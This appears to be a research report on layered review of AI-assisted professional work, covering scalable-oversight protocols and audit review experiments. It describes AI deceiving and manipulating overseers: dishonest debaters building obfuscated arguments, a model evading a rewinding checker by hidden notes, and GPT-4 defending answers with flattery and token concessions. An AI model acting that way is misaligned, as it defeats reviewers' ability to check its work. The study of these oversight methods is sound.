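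All three proposals depend on their layers not missing the same errors. In debate, this conflicts with the need for evenly matched debaters. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides, but this also gives both sides the same blind spots.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and in 2020 they reported a problem they could not fix. *Debate update* explains that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

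For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but finding its factors may be far beyond both debaters. Suppose the number is the product of two different primes and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. After three rounds, the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having chosen the range that contains the factor. In the other 999 cases, the challenged claim is true and the dishonest debater seems to have been right.

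Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. Honest arguments can look much the same. Two of their honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

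They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. This limits amplification as well as debate, because a person combining a hundred plausible answers also can't tell which one is false. A partner who spot-checks 5 of 40 citations faces a smaller version of the same problem, but can still open the other 35.

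*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win even against an opponent with exponentially more. These protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

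### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the prover, still splits its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the last one. In each round, the prover gains if the estimate is off in the direction it named and loses if it is off in the other.

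In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while also treating it as certain that exactly one is false. It therefore assigns the number no chance of being prime, without locating the factor. If the prover challenges one of the estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since nine of the ten claims are true and the prover can't identify which, it gains nothing on average.

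The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is "stable" earns at least a certain payoff on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that limits the prover's average payoff to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore expect at most about 70% of that payoff against such an estimator. If the prover trains against estimators that respond well to it, giving correct answers becomes its best strategy.

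An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only moderate doubt about its conclusion. The number ρ measures this. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority finding changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Stability is a precise version of Barnes and Christiano's idea of a robust argument.

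The prover can win with a true argument only if it is stable, although the estimator can defeat a false one without stability. If every argument the prover can find is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is correct. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those parts of an argument to proof-checking software. In code review, the prover would have to supply enough tests to make the program convincing even if the estimator doubts any single one.

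The theorem also does not yet provide a working method. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof constructs it from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find it some other way. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The guarantee covers average payoffs, not the verdict in each debate, and the protocol does not correct systematic errors in human judgment. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper, found and fixed the error. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

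### Checking an AI that cannot remember the last question

Debate needs at least one side to argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement, building on earlier work by Lijie Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi. The method applies when a computation looks up many facts or human judgments and changing a small share of them would not change its result. The AI has to prove that its result follows from the answers it claims to have found. If the result is still wrong, more than that share of the answers must be false. If the share is 5%, a checker who compares 59 randomly chosen answers with the source has a 95% chance of finding a false one, even if there are millions of answers.

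A dishonest AI might try to adjust each answer to fit the questions so far. The checker prevents this by saving the AI's state and restoring it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. It also doesn't cover work that a single error can ruin, such as a court brief with one invented case.

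### How far the comparison with juniors goes

Both amplification and recursive reward modelling borrow from human organisations. Leike and colleagues describe a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can work one after another and have no office politics or conflicting interests. The copies also need to do only slightly better together than one would alone, because training can build on even a small improvement.

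That argument assumes that training has worked. A junior auditor who signs off a check without doing it risks a career and perhaps a licence, and will remember being caught. A copy of a model has no career to lose, so if training has produced a model that misreports, developers can retrain it, but a supervisor can't deter it by threatening dismissal.

A supervisor can question a model in ways that are impossible with a person. Barnes and Christiano's debate rules save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the argument has gone since then, so it can't choose whichever meaning is now convenient. A junior whom the manager questions in March remembers what they told the senior in February and can keep their answers consistent with it. But the junior may also remember something that never reached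 the file, such as a warehouse manager who avoided the question about late shipments.

Running a model again is also cheap. A firm could have several fresh copies check each of the forty invoices and send a person to look wherever they disagree, though agreement would prove less. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that certain AI systems can't secretly pursue goals of their own, warns that copies with the same internal settings may all fail in the same way. A flaw in a widely used model can turn up in every file, whereas a careless junior's mistakes affect only their own workpapers. The critique also warns that if AI helps to write the monitoring software, a fault in the AI can weaken the checks meant to catch it.

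The advantages also depend on having access to the model. A partner who receives only a finished brief can't restore the state the model was in when it wrote a paragraph, or question a copy that hasn't been told which citations the partner has already checked. The partner can ask a new copy to defend the paragraph, but its explanation may have little to do with how the first copy wrote it.

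## Audit experiments on human preparers and reviewers

In the earlier error model, each reviewer caught half of the errors that reached them. In experiments, real auditors catch about half, or somewhat fewer. Researchers typically write workpapers for an imaginary client, plant errors in them, ask auditors to review them and count how many of the errors they find. Most of these experiments predate generative AI, so they show what layered review could achieve when people did the work.

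### How many planted errors reviewers find

Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, summarised the earlier experiments and concluded that reviewers rarely found more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified tasks. Knowing the client's industry helps reviewers find errors. Gold and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Owhoso and colleagues in which industry specialists found 75% of the errors common in their industry. That experiment was somewhat more realistic than most, and overall detection was still below half.

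These rates describe one person reviewing a file, so they do not measure the share of errors that survives a whole audit. A second reviewer would find some of what the first one missed, and at work a reviewer can ask the junior what a figure means. But reviewers probably also find a larger share of errors in experiments than they would at work, partly because they know someone is studying them. Researchers probably plant more errors per file than most juniors make, and inspectors tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. So a manager who has just read forty clean workpapers may find less than half of the errors in the next one.

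Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that reviewers were also overconfident in their judgments about errors. They found no difference between staff auditors and seniors, or between mechanical and conceptual errors. A senior's confidence that they checked a file thoroughly is therefore weak evidence to the manager that they did.

Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, describes a 1989 experiment by Moeckel and Plumlee that tested auditors' recognition of evidence from workpapers they had reviewed. The auditors were often as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, including when they mistook their own inferences for evidence they had seen. A manager could therefore sincerely tell a partner that the file contains a shipping record when the manager had only inferred this from the junior's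 note.

### Which ranks find which errors

In 1994, Robert Ramsay found that managers were better than seniors at detecting conceptual errors, while seniors were better at detecting mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, repeated the comparison one rank lower. Seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately than staff auditors, who were more accurate on mechanical errors. When Harding and Trotman combined the reviewers into composite groups, those with one senior and one staff auditor did better than those with two seniors or two staff auditors.

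This fits the earlier model, in which reviewers who miss different errors catch more together. It is also the best experimental evidence that the ranks in an audit team do more than repeat one another's work.

Researchers had suggested that the pattern arises because each rank organises its knowledge of errors differently. Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, tested this explanation with managers, seniors and staff auditors. The ranks did organise their knowledge differently, and the differences were associated with how well they found conceptual errors but not mechanical ones. The staff auditors' advantage on mechanical errors must have another source, perhaps that they have done the underlying work more recently.

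Even if each rank is better at finding one kind of error, assigning each rank that kind can make review less accurate. Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, gave a realistic set of workpapers to 35 managers and 39 seniors. Half looked for all errors, and the other half specialised, with seniors concentrating on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate, and according to Bamber and Ramsay's 2001 summary they also took longer on average. The combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than those of either rank alone.

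One possible reason is that a reviewer has to look into an error to find out what kind it is. A wrong shipping date may be a copying slip or a sign that the junior does not understand why the date matters. Specialised review may also have been unfamiliar, since many auditors normally reviewed everything. All the participants came from one firm, and specialised reviewers might do better at a firm that trains them for it. Still, the experiment gives firms a reason not to tell managers to ignore mechanical errors.

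### Reading against the preparer's conclusion

Reviewers also approach evidence differently from preparers. According to Ballou's account of the research, preparers mostly look for evidence that confirms an explanation and seldom consider others unless told to. Libby and Trotman found in 1993 that reviewers, after evaluating the information behind a preparer's conclusion, recalled more of the evidence that contradicted it than of the evidence that supported it. Ismail and Trotman found a year later that reviewers also thought of more alternative explanations than preparers did.

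In the invoice test, a manager who looks for evidence against the conclusion is more likely to remember the two late shipments than the 38 invoices that matched. But the manager can recall that evidence only if the file contains it, and an AI-generated summary might leave out the late shipments or mention only the client's explanation.

In a 1983 experiment, Bamber found that reviewers also adjusted for the preparer's reliability when using the preparer's judgment. This adjustment is sensible and lets a manager give a newcomer's work less weight than an experienced senior's. But the manager has to know whose reliability to consider, which is hard if a reliable junior has handed in a draft from an AI system the manager has never used.

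Reviewers also send work back with review notes, which Ballou says list a workpaper's deficiencies and tell the preparer what follow-up work to do. Experiments that count planted errors mostly leave out this exchange. A reviewer who does not recognise an error may still ask a question that exposes it, provided the preparer checks source documents, such as shipping records, to answer it. If the preparer instead passes the question to the AI system that wrote the draft, the reviewer may get a fluent answer but no new evidence.

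Writing notes may also have a drawback. Ballou gave reviewers from two international firms, who all had specialised knowledge of financial services, a workpaper about an unexpected change in an account. The risk was that they would accept a harmless explanation from the client when the accounts were wrong. Ballou told some reviewers to write notes, gave others general guidance on evaluating this kind of analysis, and gave the remaining groups both or neither. Telling reviewers to write notes raised the risk of accepting a wrong explanation, the guidance lowered it, and the two effects offset each other when reviewers had both.

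Ballou suggests that writing notes took up attention the reviewers needed to think of other explanations. The experiment measured the reviewers' judgments of the workpaper before any junior could reply, so it does not show that notes make an audit worse. A note that sends the junior back to the client could still reveal the problem.

### What knowing the preparer changes

Firms let reviewers check trusted juniors more lightly, and an experiment offers some support for this. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) distinguished two kinds of preparer error. A classification error is a wrong decision about one sampled item, such as treating a late shipment as a match. A conclusion error is a wrong inference from the sample to all the items, such as deciding that the whole ledger is sound. Reviewers who did not know the preparer repeated more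 of the preparer's work but did not detect more classification errors.

Reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors on a complex task than reviewers who did not, but the two groups performed alike on a routine task. Perhaps the reviewers who knew the preparer spent less effort on repeating the work and more on checking the reasoning. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to respond to AI drafts simply by asking reviewers to redo more of the work, since the extra repetition in this experiment did not uncover more errors.

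Knowing the preparer can also distort a reviewer's judgment. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, studied managers and seniors who worked together and whom their firms had rated as outstanding or average. Each manager judged memos by one outstanding and one average senior, first with the names shown and later without. The average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos higher than the average seniors' only when they could see the names. The outstanding managers did not show this effect.

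For the average managers, the name seems to have raised the rating more than anything they could see in the memo. The design leaves some doubt, because the managers always saw the names first and might have remembered or guessed some of the authors the second time. If the effect is real, an outstanding senior's reputation would also raise the rating of an AI-written memo, even if the senior had not read it closely before handing it in.

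### Workpapers written to persuade

In 1997, Rich, Solomon and Trotman proposed that researchers treat audit review as persuasion. Preparers want the reviewer to approve their work, so they style their workpapers to look good to that reviewer. Reviewers know this because they have been preparers themselves, and they learn to discount the styling. A reviewer who has approved the work then has to present it to the next person up, and so becomes a preparer. For example, a senior who has signed the invoice test has a reason to make it look convincing to the manager.

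On this account, a tidy workpaper never reflected only care, even when a junior wrote all of it. Styling a workpaper to suit the manager isn't necessarily deceptive, since a manager who cares about clear cross-references may get them. But a junior with limited time may also put the most work into whatever the manager usually looks at.

Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, examined whether experienced public-sector auditors style their workpapers for reviewers, and whether reviewers see through the styling. Seniors and managers believed that their reviewers differed substantially in what they looked for, and reported changing both the presentation and the content of workpapers to suit them. The evidence that they noticed juniors doing the same for them was weaker.

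Gold and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Tan and Trotman in which the number of errors reviewers found depended on which kinds of error the preparer had emphasised and on how sensitive the reviewer was to preparers' attempts to win approval. Reviewers presumably develop that sensitivity by working with people who seek approval in recognisable ways. An AI system can polish everything evenly, so the reviewer may not find the usual signs of where a junior put in less work.

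A reviewer's opinion can also influence the work under review. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Those who learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence saw individual items as more consistent with that view, and their final judgments also moved towards it. The partner may then treat an auditor's agreement as independent support, even though the partner's own opinion helped produce it.

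### Whether a second checker relaxes

Most of the audit experiments measured how well individual reviewers performed. They did not test whether a manager checks work less carefully after seeing the senior's initials. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of checking, and it is mixed.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, summarises the earlier experiments. In 1997, Conte and Jacobs had people check a document after someone else had reviewed it. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. Cymek and Manzey (2022) found a similar effect in a simulated chemical plant, where people checked product quality while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results put in much less effort, while those who saw no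 results did not reduce their effort. Pairs found more defects than one person working alone, whether or not the second checker saw the first's results.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. People searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, partners could not see each other's results. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%. Two independent solo searchers would be expected to find 64%, so having a partner did not appear to make people search less carefully.

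In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine letters unmarked in the last quarter.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Letters found in last quarter (of 9) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
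| First of two | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second of two | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first ones, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors may come from the first ones trying harder because someone would see their results. The differences in letters found could easily be due to chance. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate relaxing. When Cymek pooled the finds of first and second inspectors, the pairs still found 67% of the letters in the last quarter.

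Sharing a task can also remove the whole benefit of a second person. In Cymek's earlier *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system together and didn't expect individual feedback each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

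Second checkers therefore seem most likely to check less carefully when they can see the first person's results, have found that person reliable and are busy with other work. All three conditions are common for an audit manager in the busy season. The size of the effect could be quite different in a firm, because Cymek's participants in 2024 came from a university pool and earned €20, whereas an auditor who signs has a career at stake.

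Errors can also come to light after every reviewer has finished. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found an error this late that suggested the client's accounts were materially wrong. Some imagined an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from, and others imagined one that blamed people for them. With mechanical errors, auditors were more willing to report in the office that learned from mistakes, and more willing to report their own error than a colleague's. With conceptual errors, neither the type of office nor who had made the error made a difference. The reluctance to report a colleague's error appeared only in the office that blamed people.

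The study measured stated willingness to report errors, and people may report less often than they say they would. It also does not show how a junior would treat an AI system's error. Reporting one would not get a colleague into trouble, but it could reveal that the junior had not checked the draft.

### What changes when no junior did the work

The detection rates from these experiments are a reasonable first guess for AI drafts that contain the same kinds of error, because a wrong total looks the same whoever produced it. But Gold and colleagues define mechanical errors as wrong calculations or wrong transfers of numbers already in the audit file, which a reviewer can find by comparing one page with another. If an AI system invents a shipping record and refers to it consistently, the pages agree, and the reviewer would have to go outside the file to find the error. A 50% detection rate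 for wrong sums is weak evidence of how often reviewers do that.

The working relationship between reviewer and junior is harder to replace. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 practising audit seniors reviewed a junior's search for unpaid bills that a client had not recorded. The researchers varied whether the junior worked in the reviewer's own office or abroad, and whether the junior was likely to return the next year. Reviewers gave more coaching to juniors who were likely to return, for example by asking probing questions instead of simply requesting corrections. They also felt more connected to local juniors, and coached more when they felt more connected.

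The reviewers who coached more also found more of the planted errors, though they took longer. The researchers did not assign people to coach, so more careful reviewers may both coach more and find more errors. If coaching does make reviewers look harder, they may look less hard when they believe nobody will learn from their comments, though a junior who has to defend an AI draft could still learn from them.

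Reviewers also learn to review by first doing the work. Carrasco studied this in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* (2016) because audit firms had begun sending routine tests to service centres, in some cases as much as 20% of core audit work. Carrasco quotes a PCAOB official complaining that new auditors "are not getting that experience with basic blocking and tackling". In the experiment, some participants prepared a basic audit test while others only reviewed one, and then everyone reviewed a similar test. Those who had prepared the first test found more mechanical errors in the second, especially if a high-ranking auditor was in the room.

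This fits the idea that staff auditors are good at finding mechanical errors because they have recently done the work. If AI takes over the same routine tests, the people firms later promote to reviewer could have less of that skill. Carrasco's volunteers were accounting students, and the second task followed soon after the first, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. It also does not show whether a junior would learn as much from checking an AI system's tests of forty invoices line by line as from testing the invoices from scratch.

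## Experiments in which people review work made with AI

The audit experiments mostly tested reviewers on work that people had prepared. The closest comparable test with generative AI is *GPT in the Loop*, by Yang, Allen and colleagues. In June 2023, they asked mid-level managers at a major consulting firm to judge research briefs by junior analysts. Managers use such briefs to pitch to potential clients.

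### Briefs written with and without ChatGPT

Two master's students with consulting experience played the analysts. They wrote four briefs for invented clients without a language model, then revised each with ChatGPT, using 138 prompts in all. Each manager read both versions of two briefs, in random order. The researchers told the managers in one classroom which versions had been revised with ChatGPT, but did not tell those in the other. Of the 45 managers who came, 27 finished. Sixteen of them knew the source and 11 did not.

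The managers who weren't told whether the analysts had used ChatGPT could not work it out. They thought the analysts had used it for 77% of the briefs revised with ChatGPT and for 77% of the briefs written without it. The managers who were told did not entirely believe it, and thought the analysts had used ChatGPT for 41% of the briefs written without it.

The managers also misjudged how long the briefs had taken to write. Across both groups, they guessed an average of 14.6 hours per brief, with guesses ranging from 1 hour to 100. The analysts had needed 38.5 hours for all eight, or just under five hours each. Managers who didn't know the source guessed that the ChatGPT versions had taken about 50% longer than the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Most of the difference disappeared among managers who did know.

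On quality, managers who didn't know the source judged a partner 9 percentage points more likely to accept the ChatGPT versions of the brief. Managers who knew the source said they would put 13 percentage points more of the material into the client pitch than managers who didn't, and this held for both versions. Yang and colleagues conclude that disclosing the use of ChatGPT improves the evaluation. The figures fit at least as well with the explanation that managers feel more comfortable with any brief once they know how the analysts made it. Because so few managers finished, the gap may also reflect a difference between the two classrooms.

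The experiment was an easy test of layered review because the analysts had written every brief themselves before they opened ChatGPT. A junior who starts with a generated draft may know much less about its contents. The researchers planted no errors, and the managers rated the briefs' appeal rather than their accuracy. The experiment is therefore evidence that managers can't recognise AI-assisted work by its appearance, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a false figure, or look harder for one if they knew AI had been used.

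### Whether authors understand what they hand in

A manager who can't judge work by reading it can still question the person who produced it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well that person might answer. They had 52 programmers write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

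The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can identify what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Much of a code reviewer's job is to identify the same things. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

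The finished programs would have given a reviewer the opposite impression. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. The AI group was also about two minutes faster on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

Using AI did not always go with a low score. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done:

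| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
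| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people in the first and fourth rows could have handed in almost identical code, yet one group understood it far better. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Still, the table suggests that a reviewer might learn more by asking how the code handles a missing record than by asking whether the programmer used AI, since all 24 of these people did.

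The overall gap is also too small for a manager to infer much about any one person. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. A manager who assumed that every AI user didn't understand the work would often be wrong.

More than half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. But all of them were new to this library, so the result may not apply to an author who uses AI for familiar work. Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the task, and Anthropic notes that it may not predict long-term skill. The assistant was an older chatbot, GPT-4o, and some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using AI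 agents, which need fewer questions and so require less thought about the task.

### Putting the question to the model instead

A junior who can't answer a manager's question may pass it to the AI system that wrote the draft. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, written by Walsh for MIT's business school, summarises a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues of what happens when professionals question a model directly. The researchers recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The employees wrote 4,339 prompts, and in many of them they asked the model to clarify or justify a suggestion.

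GPT-4 usually responded to such challenges with more arguments for its original answer. Its first replies added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant pressed further, the replies shifted to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, which presents the same research, also mentions large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested.

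Some of GPT-4's replies conceded a point in wording only. One told the consultant "You are correct in your assessment", and others apologised for errors but described them as minor. A manager who asks a junior about the two late shipments can learn something from a hesitant answer, but GPT-4's replies became more elaborate under questioning whether or not the first answer was sound.

Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants gave way, so the research is better evidence of the pressure they faced than of its effect. It is also appropriate for a model to keep its answer when the answer is right. A model that dropped its conclusion at every challenge would be no more useful to a reviewer, who would only get their own opinion back. The reviewer needs something to check outside the conversation, and the researchers recommend verifying facts there. They also suggest asking for neutral, academic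 answers instead of confident narrative ones. Their evidence comes from a single model, which is now several generations old.

### Auditors who trust AI evidence too little

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss sound evidence because a computer produced it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla studied this aversion among auditors before generative AI reached audit firms, and published their work in 2022. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors.

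The seniors reviewed a bank's estimate of how much it would lose on bad loans. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the estimate was too low and the bank's profit therefore too high. Some seniors learned that this evidence came from the firm's human valuation specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence and the description of its accuracy were otherwise identical. The researchers also varied how the bank had arrived at its figure. In one version, loan officers and analysts had used their judgment and various methods. In the other, the bank had applied detailed market data in a uniform way, though it had selected the data itself.

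When the client bank's method looked systematic, seniors with AI evidence proposed smaller corrections to the bank's figure than seniors with the same evidence from human specialists. This difference did not appear when the method was visibly subjective. The method's orderliness, a surface cue, therefore influenced the seniors more when the opposing evidence came from AI.

Distrusting AI here meant accepting more of an inflated profit, so it was not the cautious choice. A manager who trusts AI-generated work less must rely more on something else, which may be the client's explanation.

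More recent research suggests that the aversion depends partly on how auditors feel about their own skills. Moone (2026), in *Study*, a University of Illinois news article, describes two experiments by Mark Peecher and colleagues with experienced auditors from several major firms in the Netherlands. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. Both groups then worked through a seemingly unrelated audit case that included good advice based heavily on an AI system. Those who wrote about a weakness were more likely to discount the advice severely. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute as a neutral comparison.

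Peecher and colleagues think auditors who feel weak at AI become defensive when their firm heavily emphasizes it, and protect themselves by rejecting what it produces. If so, two managers could treat the same AI-supported workpaper differently for reasons unrelated to the workpaper. The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was an improvement, but the experiments don't show that confident auditors are better at telling good AI advice from bad. Their confidence might make them accept both.

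Over-reliance on AI and aversion to it can occur in the same firm, and even in the same person. A manager may approve, with little scrutiny, a fluent AI-generated draft that a junior presents as their own, then dismiss a well-supported warning labelled as AI output. In both cases the manager responds more to the apparent source than to the evidence.

### Why people keep AI use from the next reviewer

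Some people also think less of work because AI helped to write it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites a 2024 working paper by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott in which people evaluating applications for a non-profit marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, although nobody had instructed them to.

Such a penalty gives juniors a reason not to disclose that they used AI. If they admit it, they are certain to be penalized, but if they keep quiet, they face only the reviewer's general suspicion unless someone finds out later. In the consulting experiment, that suspicion fell equally on briefs written with and without ChatGPT. Juniors who did the work without AI therefore come under the same suspicion and have no easy way to prove their case.

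People may keep their AI use to themselves even when disclosing it carries no penalty. In the study by Yang and colleagues, managers did not mark down briefs they knew to be AI-assisted. They wanted their analysts to disclose AI use, rating this 4.3 out of 5 on average, but rated telling their own supervisors about their own use only about 3.6. Perhaps they feared that their supervisors would react worse than they had. A manager who holds both views would receive disclosures from analysts but pass fewer of them on to supervisors.

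More information about AI use is lost at each layer of review. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts use AI for half of all briefs, that they tell the manager 80% of the time when they do, and that managers pass this on 60% of the time. Of every 100 briefs, 50 are AI-assisted, and the partner is told about 24 of them. The other 26 are among the 76 briefs that arrive with no mention of AI. A partner who assumes that a person wrote those 76 without AI will be wrong about a third of the time, even though most analysts and managers reported the AI use they knew about.

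Asking people directly whether they used AI is of limited help. In an experiment by Almog and colleagues, 208 online workers wrote picture captions and were then asked whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT. Thirteen said yes. The researchers then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 expected it to. Even with this incentive, only half of the 26 people who had pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions expected a flag. The other half were not necessarily all hiding AI use, since some may have pasted text they had written elsewhere.

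Forbidding AI does not reliably prevent people from using it either. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% still did despite explicit warnings. These were online workers with little to lose. An auditor risks more by lying to a manager, but also by admitting to a shortcut. Later sections cover interviews with employees about hiding AI use, and the rules that require them to disclose it.

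A firm can weaken the incentive to hide AI use by applying the same extra checks to every draft, so that disclosing it doesn't bring more scrutiny. However, reviewers then spend time checking work that may not need it, and the firm loses part of the value of disclosure, which is to show reviewers where to look.

### When the first reviewer is an AI system

Firms can save time and money by letting AI do some of the reviewing. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 to grade all the captions with ChatGPT, and writing and running the program took a day. Three graduate students took 54 hours each to grade the same captions and together cost $6,480.

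The researchers wanted to find out whether workers behave differently when the judge is an AI. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the rest that a graduate student would. In each group, workers earned a dollar for each caption among the best 30% for its picture. Later, both ChatGPT and the students graded every caption.

| | Expected ChatGPT to judge | Expected a person to judge |
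|---|---|---|
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Students' grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers who expected AI to judge their captions pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that they relied more on outside tools. They also wrote longer captions in less time. Almog and colleagues report that these captions were worse than others of the same length, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. The students gave roughly one extra point for every 100 characters, so the expected gain from the 22 additional characters was about 0.22 points. The actual gain was only 0.10, about 0.12 points less.

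This finding is weaker than a plain drop in quality would be, because the students gave the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher grades overall. The extra length may have been useful detail. The type of judge also influenced the length, so comparing only captions of equal length could mislead. The increase in pasting is clearer and matters more for layered review. If an AI checker becomes the first reviewer of a junior's workpapers, the junior may also hand more of the preparation to AI, and the manager could be the first person to read the work closely. It is uncertain whether auditors would react like online caption writers.

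An AI review can also shape the human reviews that follow. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried this with one paper that a large AI conference had rejected. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a detailed critique without a rating, then asked four new people to each assess the critique and rate the paper. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6.

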